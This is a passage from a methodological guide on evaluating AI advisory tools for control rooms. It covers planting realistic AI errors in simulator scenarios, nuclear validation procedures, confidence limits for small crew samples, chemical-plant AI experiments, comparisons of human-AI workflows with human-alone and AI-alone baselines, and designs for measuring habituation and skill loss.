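R is the share of cases in which the person follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and H is the person's accuracy without it. Rearranging the formula shows that the AI helps only if A is greater than H. If a nurse is right 80% of the time, the AI must be wrong in fewer than 20% of cases to help her, however often she follows it. The model assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and that their own judgement is equally good whether the AI is right or wrong. The nursing study gives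 reason to doubt the second assumption, so evaluators should replace the estimate with measured gains and losses as soon as they have them.

### Planting errors

A test should use errors the tool could make in practice. The evaluator can run the tool on past data, compare its output with what happened and build scenarios from its mistakes. For GridOptions, the undeclared 70-megawatt producer is a good choice because the resulting strategy looks reasonable. An obviously bad recommendation, such as disconnecting half the region, would test only whether the operators were paying any attention.

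Operators also need some way to discover the error, such as a live measurement or a call from a colleague. If the room contains no evidence against the advice, evaluators cannot infer anything about operators' judgement from their accepting it. Such a scenario can still test how operators recover once the overload appears.

A test needs to include both missed alerts and false alarms, because a tool can fail in either way. *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) describes two alerting systems whose designers had planned tests with an alert in all or about 90% of the trials, to avoid wasting simulator time. Such tests measure compliance with alerts but reveal little about behaviour without them.

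Bad input is another source of errors. NASA's guidance on testing software lists values outside the expected range, unpredicted sequences of events, and trouble with hardware, memory or the network. In a grid control room, a measurement could freeze at its last value, or the forecast could arrive three hours late. The evaluator should feed the fault into the tool and show operators its actual output, since an invented error may be easier or harder to recognise than a real one. The evaluator should do the same with events unlike anything in the tool's training data, such as an extreme storm or a new kind of power plant.

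A test also needs good advice that looks odd, such as an unfamiliar configuration that would solve the problem. Without such advice, the evaluator can measure only one of the two reliance rates properly.

The AI should not be behind every surprise, or operators will learn to blame it. Foyle and Hooey, who tested displays for pilots taxiing at airports, distinguish four sources of unexpected events. Their examples show how an evaluator can create each one:

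- **The environment or operation changes.** Stop lights appeared unexpectedly on the taxiway and required near-emergency braking.
- **Another person makes a mistake.** A controller sent the aircraft to the wrong concourse, and corrected the instruction after 45 seconds if the pilots had not noticed.
- **Other equipment fails.** An aircraft that airport surveillance had not detected, and that was therefore missing from the pilots' map, crossed in front of them.
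- **The system under test fails.** The captain's head-up display showed a wrong route, while the map that both pilots could see showed the right one.

To find such events, Foyle and Hooey asked experts and future users for examples of each type and had them rate how critical each was. They then looked for the psychological problem that several examples had in common, such as complacency, and designed events to test for it.

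### Why the first failure counts only once

An operator who has just seen the tool fail will probably check it more carefully, so the first failure in a test differs from later ones. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the events that were the first or only one in a study, and 29% of later ones.

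The difference came entirely from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50% to 23%. For events on the cockpit instruments, it was 41% in both groups. Surprise may not explain all of the difference for outside events, because more of the first-event studies used a guidance display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. The figures do not show exactly how much surprise matters, but they are a good reason not to average first and later failures together.

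Each participant can therefore supply only one result for a truly unexpected failure. Foyle and Hooey get the most from a test session by rating in advance how much each event will disturb the participant and later trials. About 80 to 90% of scenarios are normal, so that participants come to expect the system to work. The rest contain events of low or moderate disruption, except the last, which contains the most disruptive event so that it cannot affect other trials. The wrong route on the captain's display belonged in the last trial because it could destroy trust in the system and start an argument. In one crew, the first officer did sharply tell the captain to communicate more.

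With 40 scenarios per operator, this leaves room for about six unexpected events. An evaluator who has prepared 20 scenarios with wrong advice should therefore divide them among the operators. The final trial is worth running for what the evaluator can observe, but it gives only one result per person. That is often too little to compare two versions of a tool statistically, and it affects how many crews a study needs.

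Later failures are worth measuring too, because someone who has used a tool for a year has probably seen it fail several times. The first-failure result is more relevant to the early months of use, or to a kind of error nobody has seen before.

### Checking that the scenarios do not give the error away

Participants who know what a test is about will look for errors, so researchers often give them another reason for the session. In an experiment that Newman and Foyle describe, pilots believed the researchers were measuring how accurately they navigated. During the flight, a safety pilot secretly closed a valve, which disabled two instruments. The pilots said afterwards that the failure had surprised them. Helicopter pilots in another study believed they were on a training flight. This cover story was weaker because pilots in training probably expect engine failures.

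After the session, evaluators should ask every participant whether the error surprised them and when they first suspected something. They can also compare each participant's performance just before the error with their performance in the normal scenarios, as Foyle and Hooey do for unexpected events, to confirm that the participant was working normally. If operators were already checking more measurements than usual before the bad advice appeared, something had probably alerted them.

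It also helps to try the scenarios on a colleague who does not know where the errors are. Suppose 10 of 40 scenarios contain bad advice, and the colleague picks the 10 most suspicious from their opening screens alone. Guessing would find two or three. If the colleague finds seven, those with bad advice probably share an accidental clue, such as an older date or an unusually detailed introduction. Operators may also tell each other what happened, so with a group as small as TenneT's eight users, the evaluator should change where and when the error occurs between sessions.

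Newman and Foyle point out that too many planted events also make a test less realistic, while too few make the results statistically weak. Even when participants expect the events, a test can reveal a serious problem. In one study they review, pilots knew that every approach would contain an anomaly and still missed significant ones. Operators who miss an error while looking for it will probably miss it in ordinary work too, but finding it in the test doesn't show that they would find it on a normal shift.

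## Running simulator studies with qualified operators

Once the evaluator has chosen the scenarios and measures, operators do their job with the tool in a simulator. This poses no risk to the real process and lets the evaluator give every crew the same fault at the same moment. The nuclear industry has the most complete procedure for such studies, because its regulators want evidence that crews can run a plant safely from a new control room before it enters service.

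### Integrated system validation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a guide called NUREG-0711 to review the human-factors work behind a control room. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, describe the four activities it prescribes for checking a design:

1. **Sampling operating conditions.** The plant's owner selects situations that represent what may happen over the plant's life.
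2. **Design verification.** Analysts use task analysis to check whether the displays and controls give operators what they need in those situations.
3. **Integrated system validation.** Professional operators work through the scenarios, usually on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and models the whole plant.
4. **Resolving discrepancies.** The owner deals with every fault that the checks have revealed in the interface before the plant or system goes into operation.

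Integrated system validation evaluates the whole workflow. Boring and Lau compare it to a factory acceptance test, but with criteria for operators' performance instead of software or hardware reliability.

The crews should resemble those who will run the plant in roles and number as well as qualifications. For GridOptions, this would mean a senior operator, regional operators and someone to play the regional manager who executes the switching. If the senior operator took the test alone, the test could not show whether a colleague would misread an order.

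NUREG-0711 distinguishes pass-fail measures from diagnostic ones. A pass-fail measure might be whether the crew relieves an overloaded line before the load reaches 120 percent. If a crew fails to do this, the design cannot pass until someone has found and resolved the cause. Diagnostic measures, such as workload ratings or questions about the state of the plant, help find that cause. Suppose two crews open the wrong busbar coupler because two labels on the dashboard look alike. The evaluator records a discrepancy, the designers change the labels, and crews repeat the scenario to check that the change works.

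A simulator study is meant to predict how the control room will perform in real operation. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), the NRC's companion report NUREG/CR-6393, bases that prediction on four kinds of validity. The simulated system has to match the real one (system representation), and the measures have to capture the performance that matters (performance representation). The evaluator must not run the test in a way that distorts the result (test design), and there must be enough data to support the conclusion (statistical conclusion validity). Getting enough data is often the hardest part, because a plant has few crews and always needs them for other work.

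### What eight successful crews prove

Suppose eight crews attempt a scenario and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n crews all pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all eight crews in a study pass, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 31%. At that failure rate, there is still a 5% chance that eight crews in a row would pass. If one crew in ten fails, the chance is 43%.

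| Crews that all pass | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A study therefore needs 59 crews, all of them passing, to show that fewer than 5% of crews would fail. If one crew fails, the study needs 93 crews in total. Even if all eight of TenneT's GridOptions users took part and each succeeded in one trial, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 31%.

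Several runs by the same crew provide less information than the same number of runs by different crews. Eight crews with six scenarios each produce 48 runs, which would lower the limit to about 6% if the runs were independent. But a crew that communicates badly will probably do so in every scenario. If the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 48 runs provide about as much information as 48 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3), or roughly 19, independent runs, and the limit is about 14%. That limit is for the average failure rate across the six scenarios, so the rate in the hardest one could be higher.

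To compare two versions of a control room, an evaluator needs about 34 crews, each tested in both versions, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, by the usual calculation. Showing that a new control room is no worse than the old one usually takes even more data. Boring and Lau are more optimistic, estimating that full-scope simulator studies typically need more than 10 data points per condition to show a significant difference for a medium-sized effect.

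### How evaluators make up for small numbers

One remedy is to make the scenarios harder, so that weaknesses are more likely to appear. If 3% of crews would fail on a normal day, a test with eight crews has only a 22% chance of producing at least one failure. If the scenario is hard enough that 30% would fail, the chance rises to 94%. However, the result no longer estimates how often crews fail in ordinary operation. Crews may also fail a very hard scenario for reasons unrelated to the tool, so the evaluator has to find out why they failed. Experienced operators and human-factors specialists need ample time together to write such scenarios, and Boring and Lau point out that these specialists are scarce too.

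Measures of the process can reveal more than a pass or a fail. Suppose crews have ten minutes to relieve an overload, and eight crews take six minutes on average with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times follow a normal distribution, the evaluator can use a standard table of tolerance limits to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of crews would finish within 9.2 minutes (6 + 3.19 × 1). The evaluator would have needed 59 crews to reach that conclusion by counting passes.

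The saving depends entirely on the assumed distribution, and eight results are too few to check it. Response times often have a long tail, and a crew that misdiagnoses the fault may take half an hour. The method is also sensitive to variation between crews. With a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the limit would be 10.8 minutes, and the results would no longer show that the crews are fast enough.

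Experts who watch the crews can notice problems that the measures miss, such as an operator who reaches the right answer by luck. Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019) relied on such observation when they scaled down validation for Duke Energy, an American electricity company that was upgrading turbine controls and modernising control rooms at four nuclear units on three sites. NUREG-0711 suits new plants and large safety upgrades, but there is little guidance for upgrades that do not affect safety systems. The team therefore used a graded approach, in which the effort depends on what is at stake. They combined targeted scenarios, expert assessments and observations, simple rating scales, and interviews with the crews about each scenario.

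The performance measures agreed with what the experts observed. The upgrade project team and the plants' managers considered the discrepancies relevant and resolved them satisfactorily. This is good evidence that the approach finds real problems, but measuring how many it misses would require comparing it with a full validation of the same upgrade. Relying on expert review also makes the evaluation somewhat less objective, since the result depends on who is watching and what they expect to see.

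Testing in several stages gathers evidence throughout development. Boring and Lau criticise the nuclear industry for concentrating on the final validation, when faults are most expensive to correct and designers may want approval more than advice. They recommend testing early and often, using simple methods where those are enough, and documenting how the design and the operators' performance improved. They still recommend a final validation to confirm the design.

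However, early tests use up scarce crews that the final test also needs. Operators who helped improve a display know it better than their colleagues do, so they are less suitable for the final test. Each stage also tests a different version of the tool, so the evaluator cannot simply add eight passes in the spring to eight in the autumn and report sixteen passes.

### What nuclear specialists say about AI and higher automation

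In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both human-factors psychologists at the NRC, discuss new reactor designs in which operators mainly supervise automated systems. They expect the problems Bainbridge described in process plants to become more pronounced, with long periods of low engagement followed by sudden peaks in mental load when something goes wrong.

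If the fault appears a minute into a simulator scenario, every operator will still be alert. To test whether operators can step in after a quiet shift, the evaluator has to include the quiet hours. These hours make each run much longer and more expensive, so a crew can complete fewer runs.

Morrow and Hughes Green still expect applicants to use integrated system validation to show that workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits. The guidance for the NRC's new licensing rule, Part 53, lets NRC staff adjust the depth of a review to the design's safety significance, novelty and demands on people. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on highly automated designs, remote operation and new staffing models.

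Bye (2026) deals with AI more directly in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants. He first asks whether an AI tool is part of the control loop, meaning the operators and other functions that directly influence the plant in real time. A tool that searches old incident reports for engineers is outside the loop, but it is inside if it advises operators during a disturbance. Bye would then apply the stricter requirements for advisory systems in a control room.

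Bye argues that these requirements should apply whether a system contains a language model or conventional software. In both cases, he says, developers should validate the whole system in use with its users. He warns that an AI that is right 94% of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around 10⁻⁶.

No simulator study can demonstrate such a rate, because by the formula above, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Bye proposes limiting what the AI can receive and affect, and keeping independent safety systems behind it. The safety claim can then rest on the conventional systems instead of the AI. For an advisory tool, the simulator study would have to show that operators can use the tool and cope when it is wrong, which is a more realistic aim.

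### The chemical-plant experiments

Some of the most detailed experiments with AI advice in a simulated control room come from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems (CISC), a European research project. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe how 92 people operated a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them equally among four set-ups:

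| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each set-up adds one feature to the previous one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the AI from that of better alarms. If they had compared only groups 1 and 4, they would have attributed the effect of the coloured alarms to the AI as well.

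The AI combined two models. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge of the plant, predicted failures before the alarm, identified the cause and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), calculated the exact setting for a valve or other control. The screen showed that setting only if it fell within the probabilistic model's plausible range, and otherwise showed just the range.

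Everyone faced the same three faults in order of increasing difficulty. First, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. Then the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump's power. In the third scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes they had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault. The researchers recorded the participants' actions, eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. They also asked SPAM questions during each scenario and had participants complete NASA-TLX and SART afterwards.

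**Ratings.** The groups' ratings differed most clearly on the alarms. In the first scenario, group 1 rated the help it received in telling priorities apart at 2.81 on average, while the other groups' averages were between 4.27 and 4.43. (The paper describes the scale once as 1 to 5 and once as 1 to 7.) The difference is unsurprising because group 1's alarms were all white.

Adding the AI to the on-screen procedures made no significant difference to any of the ratings. In the second scenario, group 2, which used paper procedures, rated the support from procedures significantly higher than group 4 did (4.57 against 3.98). That result is weak evidence, because the researchers made more than 27 comparisons and chance alone would make one or two of them significant. The lack of a significant difference from adding the AI is also weak evidence that it had no effect. With 21 people per group in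 this analysis, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

**Performance.** *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups, totaling 47 participants, one with AI support and one without. Both had on-screen procedures. The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately, triggered fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But plant outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. If the acceptance criterion had been fewer accidents and shutdowns, the AI would have shown almost no benefit.

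The overall performance measure would also be unsuitable as an acceptance criterion. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) rated participants "optimal" if their recovery time was in the fastest quarter, "good" if it was in the next quarter, and "poor" otherwise. Half the participants are therefore "poor" however well everyone does. Such a ranking can show which group was faster, but an acceptance criterion needs a fixed limit.

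Participants with the AI scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, SART and SPAM. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the AI increased situation awareness, but their results show the opposite. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the tool improved performance and reduced workload, but that situation awareness could decline as operators came to depend on its guidance.

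The timing and content of the questions may explain part of the decline. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many participants answered SPAM questions at around minutes 6, 8 and 12. Participants with the AI received the first question as early as minute 2, because its suggestions came sooner, and their questions also referred to the suggestion. They may have scored lower because they had less time to understand the fault. A fair comparison would need the same questions at the same point in the event.

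**Behaviour.** The same paper's observations help explain why faster work did not lead to clearly better outcomes. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and a few turned to the AI only when time was short. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

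Some problems had nothing to do with the AI. One participant meant to close a window but hit the emergency shutdown, because both buttons were blue. In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. Questionnaires after the session would probably not have revealed how these errors happened.

### A pilot study with one grid expert

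The grid study by Wenskovitch and colleagues used a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory but had only one participant. He solved seven scenarios with and without the AI's recommendations, over three part-days that began with training. He was slower with the AI in four scenarios and faster in three. In one of those three, he remembered the solution from an earlier session.

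Because the study had only one participant, the researchers could not separate the effect of the tool from the effects of practice, scenario order or his personal habits. His times tended to fall throughout the experiment, which suggests he was still learning. In one scenario, his solution with the AI required fewer changes to the grid, but he took about twice as long, reported more mental demand and trusted the AI less than his usual procedures. A study of one person cannot show whether other operators would consider fewer grid changes worth these drawbacks.

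The pilot was better at exposing faults in the design. The tool identified locations by number, although operators know substations by name. It also recommended cutting off customers too often. Operators do this only as a last resort, and the expert in the pilot solved every scenario without it. Other operators would probably have run into the same problems, and finding them with one expert took much less effort than finding them with eight crews would have. The tool was still at an early stage, level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. A pilot is worth running at that stage, as long as nobody presents its times as evidence that the tool helps or harms.

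### Signs of a weak study

Tests with students can reveal that two buttons look too similar, but they are a poor guide to how experienced crews will use advice. In the chemical-plant experiments, participants with more industry experience tended to prefer the on-screen procedures, while those with the least preferred the AI. Yet participants who were more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more. These results don't establish whether professional operators would rely on the tool more or less than the students did. The participants also worked individually, so the study could not show whether a colleague would have caught their mistakes.

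Too little practice can distort the result in either direction. The chemical-plant participants had a five-minute video and 30 to 45 minutes of training to learn the plant, the procedures and the displays. Some of those who overlooked the AI's suggestions might have noticed them after a week of use. But people new to a tool may also check it more carefully than they will after months of good advice. An evaluator can let operators practise until their times stop improving, so that they no longer miss suggestions through inexperience, but they may still check the tool more carefully than they will later.

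Readers should also check who judged the performance. In the CISC project, researchers rated the participants' SPAM answers from 1 to 5, and the team included the AI's developers. One measure was how far a participant's settings deviated from the AI's, which the researchers treated as the best possible, so a participant who improved on the AI would have scored worse on it. Outside experts can score recordings using a key agreed in advance and, where possible, without knowing which version of the tool the crew had. Full independence is difficult in a small industry, and Braarud and colleagues list it among the problems upgrade projects have to solve.

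A study without abnormal events can show only that people can use the tool when little depends on them. All three chemical-plant scenarios contained a serious plant fault, but the researchers did not design any of them to include bad advice from the AI. The results therefore cannot show whether the participants who worked faster with the AI would have noticed a wrong valve setting before entering it.

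## Comparing the workflow with the human alone and the AI alone

The chemical-plant experiments compared people with and without AI suggestions. This comparison can show whether the tool helps its users, but not whether the plant would run even better if the AI set the valves itself.

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), Khosravi and Huo argue that an organisation should keep a human-AI workflow only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. They let the organisation set the margin required over each. The two margins can differ, for example because one alternative is much cheaper to run than the other.

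### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two published studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. One study covered chest X-rays and the other melanoma, a skin cancer. Together they contain 8,723 judgements in six settings.

Clinicians and models gave a probability that the patient had the disease, and the researchers scored it with this formula:

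score = 1 − (stated probability − truth)²

Truth is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if it was not. A clinician who gives 70% for a lesion that turns out to be melanoma scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and one who gives 40% scores 0.64. The table shows average differences in points, where one point is a hundredth of this score. Points measure how close the probabilities came to the truth, so a gain of 8 points does not mean 8% more correct diagnoses.

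| Setting | Clinician with AI, compared with clinician alone | Clinician with AI, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Melanoma, AI support | +8.4 | −2.1 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +7.1 | −3.3 |

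In all six settings, clinicians did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. An evaluator who had compared aided clinicians only with unaided ones would have recommended keeping the workflow in all six.

Two of the gains over unaided clinicians could be due to chance, and the 2.1-point shortfall in the melanoma study is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −4.2 to 0. The six settings come from only two studies, so their results are not fully independent. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, and their first look may have affected later ones.

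The AI-alone baseline also shows how much of the AI's advantage people used. In the melanoma study, the AI alone beat unaided clinicians by 10.4 points, and clinicians with AI support gained 8.4 of those points, or about 80%. In the first chest X-ray setting, the AI's advantage was only 2.3 points, and clinicians gained about a quarter of it. Both workflows performed worse than the AI alone, but the melanoma workflow gained a much larger share of the AI's advantage.

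A coding benchmark showed the opposite pattern. The AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people working with the agent solved 31.11%. The benchmark's designers built it for collaboration and reported only overall scores, so the three results can't be compared task by task. Still, the results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations tend to beat both alternatives when people outperform the AI. People alone were the harder baseline to beat in this benchmark, whereas the AI alone was harder to beat in the clinical settings.

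### Choosing which cases to replay

A workflow has to pass both comparisons, so the evaluator needs enough cases for the harder one. The number of cases needed grows with the variance of the results and shrinks with the square of the gain above the required margin. If a workflow beats the human by 8 points and the AI by 2, with equal variances and no required margin, the comparison with the AI needs 16 times as many cases as the comparison with the human.

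Khosravi and Huo calculate a one-sided 95% lower bound for the workflow's gain over the human alone and another for its gain over the AI alone. They accept the workflow only if both bounds exceed their margins. Because both comparisons must pass, neither needs the stricter limit that is usually applied when testing two comparisons. If the true gain in one comparison is too small, the workflow can be accepted only if that comparison passes by chance, and the probability of that is at most about 5%.

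Once a workflow is in service, its records show only what people and AI achieved together. To find out what either would have done alone, the evaluator has to replay past cases, which costs expert time or computing. Khosravi and Huo propose giving each case two replay probabilities, one for the human alone and one for the AI alone, and drawing the replays at random. They calculate each probability as follows:

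replay probability = √[(λ × s) ÷ (η × d² × c)]

- s is the expected squared error when the evaluator predicts the baseline's result from what is already known about the case.
- c is the cost of the replay.
- d is the estimated gain over that baseline, minus the required margin.
- λ divides the effort between the two comparisons, and η keeps the expected spending within the budget.

The evaluator estimates s and d from a small pilot in which the workflow, the human alone and the AI alone all handle the same cases. A computer search then finds the λ that makes the harder comparison as easy as possible. Each case's replay probability cannot exceed 1, and a minimum above 0 ensures that every case has some chance of a replay.

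A case with four times the squared prediction error is therefore twice as likely to get a replay, and one that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to get one. For cases without a replay, the evaluator uses the predicted result. When a replay shows that a prediction was wrong, the evaluator divides the correction by the replay probability, so a correction on a case with a 20% chance counts five times. This keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it less precise.

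For a tool like GridOptions, running the software alone on past days would cost little, so the evaluator could do it for all of them. Almost the whole budget could go to paying operators to plan past days without the tool. Nobody would have carried out those plans, so the evaluator would also need a simulation to estimate the line loads they would have caused.

Khosravi and Huo tested their method on simulated data in which the workflow was better than both the human alone and the AI alone, using a pilot of 500 cases and 3,000 further cases. When one comparison was much harder than the other, 77.1% of runs with their method correctly showed that the workflow beat both, compared with 65.1% for a standard method that doesn't account for how close each comparison is to its margin. When the comparisons were about equally hard, their method did worse than the standard one (39.1% against 44.4%).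 With only 1,000 cases, no method succeeded in more than about a third of runs.

The method therefore suits services that record thousands of decisions, such as emergency dispatch. A simulator study with 40 scenarios is too small for it, but the evaluator can instead run every scenario under all three conditions. No crew should handle the same scenario twice, because it may remember the solution.

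### When the AI alone is not a real option

An organisation can't always choose the AI alone. Under the EU AI Act's oversight rules, for example, organisations will not be able to run a high-risk system with nobody in charge. The law allows different kinds of oversight, such as approving each action or watching the system and stopping it when necessary. An organisation may also require a person's approval because someone has to answer for the result.

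Rare events are another reason to keep a person involved even when the AI does better on average. Suppose that over 1,000 days the AI alone would choose an unsuitable plan on 40 days and the workflow on 60. Two of the AI's 40 bad plans would each cause a power cut, while none of the workflow's would. The AI alone would avoid 22 lesser mistakes but cause two power cuts, so it is the better choice only if a power cut does less than 11 times as much harm as a lesser mistake. A small random sample of days would probably miss both power cuts, and the evaluator would conclude that the operator only made things worse.

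If the AI is not allowed to operate alone, the decision to accept the workflow should depend on the comparison with the human alone. The AI-alone result is still worth having because it shows how much performance the organisation gives up by keeping a human involved. If the AI alone does better than the workflow, the evaluator can review the cases in which operators rejected its advice and check whether they had good reason.

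The evaluator can also compare the workflow with the most automated arrangement the rules permit. In grid planning, the software might handle quiet days itself and leave congested days to the operator, or carry out a plan unless the operator vetoes it within ten minutes. The workflow should beat those alternatives too, if the organisation could realistically adopt them.

To test many advisory tools alone, the evaluator also needs a rule that turns their output into a decision. For the Copenhagen software, the researchers could assume that a dispatcher obeys every alert. GridOptions offers 20 to 30 strategies, so the evaluator would have to specify which one counts as the decision. A rule that picks the lowest line load and one that picks the least switching could give quite different results, so the evaluator should choose the rule before the test.

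### How the effect changes with repeated use

The human-alone baseline depends on which humans take part. Without the tool, operators who have used it for a year may plan differently from operators who have never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials published since January 2023. In every trial, at least some participants used the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or persisted after people lost access to it. An AI tool found and screened the papers, and one researcher checked the extracted data, so the count may be slightly off.

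Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each at a given point in time:

- **Global effect:** the result for people who have had the tool all along, minus the result for people who have never had it.
- **Immediate effect:** the result for people using the tool for the first time, minus the result for people who have never had it.
- **Habituation effect:** the result for people who have had the tool all along, minus the result for people using it for the first time.
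- **Skilling effect:** the result for people who have just lost the tool after using it all along, minus the result for people who have never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. In an invented example, an evaluator measures the share of suitable plans after a year:

| Operators | Suitable plans |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 76% |
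| Have used it all year | 72% |
| Used it all year and have just lost it | 67% |

The immediate effect is +6 points and the habituation effect is −4, so the global effect is +2. The skilling effect is −3, which means operators who lose the tool do worse than if they had never had it.

If the evaluator tested only operators who had used the tool all year, with and without it, the benefit would appear to be 5 points (72 − 67), but 3 of those points come from the operators' loss of skill. The same mistake can occur when experienced users of the tool replay past cases to provide the human-alone baseline.

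Loss of skill also makes outages more harmful. Suppose operators perform at 70% before the tool is introduced, 72% with it, and 67% whenever it is later down. If the tool is down more than 40% of the time, the organisation would have done better not to introduce it. The Copenhagen system failed to process about a quarter of calls, so outages on a similar scale are plausible.

Whether each effect is positive or negative can suggest what to change. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people need time to learn the tool, so the organisation could provide realistic practice before live use or make the interface easier to learn. If an initial benefit fades, operators may have begun to accept all of the tool's advice or ignore all of it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, since the effects alone do not show it. Refresher training may help in either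 case. The tool could also give advice only where people are likely to benefit.

Separating the effects also keeps an evaluator from blaming habituation for a decline caused by a change in conditions. Suppose the global effect is +8 points in the first month and +2 after a year. If the immediate effect fell from +8 to +6 over the same period, perhaps because the later days were harder to forecast, only 4 of the 6 lost points come from habituation.

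### Why randomising each decision can mislead

Some trials randomise each decision, so the same person works with the tool on some cases and without it on others. The Copenhagen trial randomised calls this way, and 52 of the 274 trials in the review also randomised by decision. The design suits trials with few participants, because each one supplies results for both conditions.

However, if half of the decisions come with advice, participants get only half the exposure they would have in normal service. They have also used the tool before making many of their unassisted decisions, so those decisions may differ from those of people who have never used it. In the example above, suppose that half the exposure produces half of each change. Operators would then choose suitable plans in 74% of assisted cases and 68.5% of unassisted ones. The measured benefit would be 5.5 percentage points, although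 introducing the tool everywhere would bring only 2.

A trial can also err in the other direction and understate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the error for three simplified patterns of behaviour in which people lose no skill. In one, the more people use the algorithm, the more often they agree with it, whether or not it is right. Suppose full exposure raises agreement by 20 points and the algorithm is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions. The extra agreement eventually raises the share of correct decisions by 16 points (20 × (0.9 − 0.1)). A long trial that gives advice on half of the decisions would measure only 8 of those points.

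The trial also understates the benefit if people gradually learn to tell right advice from wrong, and overstates it if they learn from false alarms to ignore the tool. An evaluator who does not know which of these will happen cannot correct the result.

### The stepped double wedge design

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomising people instead of decisions. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. A standard stepped wedge trial includes only the staggered starts. This design is called "double" because it adds staggered stops, which make it possible to measure loss of skill.

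With four periods, the design has eight groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | Tool |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | – | – | – |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – |
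| Stops in period 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – |

In period 3, the "never" group and the group that starts in period 4 have not used the tool. The evaluator measures the immediate effect by comparing them with the people who have just started using it, and the skilling effect by comparing them with those who have just stopped. The "always" group and the group that stops in period 4 have had the tool throughout. The evaluator measures the global effect by comparing them with the people who have not used it, and the habituation effect by comparing them with the people who have just started.

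Wang and Baiocchi treat each period as a single decision. In a control room, a period would more likely be a month, so the "immediate" effect would include some habituation from the first few weeks. Shorter periods would reduce this problem but require more groups.

The design needs at least two people per period, one for each group, and far more for a precise result. Wang and Baiocchi compared its overall error in estimating the global effect with that of randomising each decision. When people increasingly agreed with the algorithm, the design had the smaller error only with more than about 175 participants if past use had a strong influence, 833 if it was moderate and 3,678 if it was weak. When false alarms led people to ignore the algorithm, the design needed about 5,827 participants if the influence was strong. When people learned to judge the advice, it needed about 260 if the influence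 was moderate. The median trial in their review had 89 participants.

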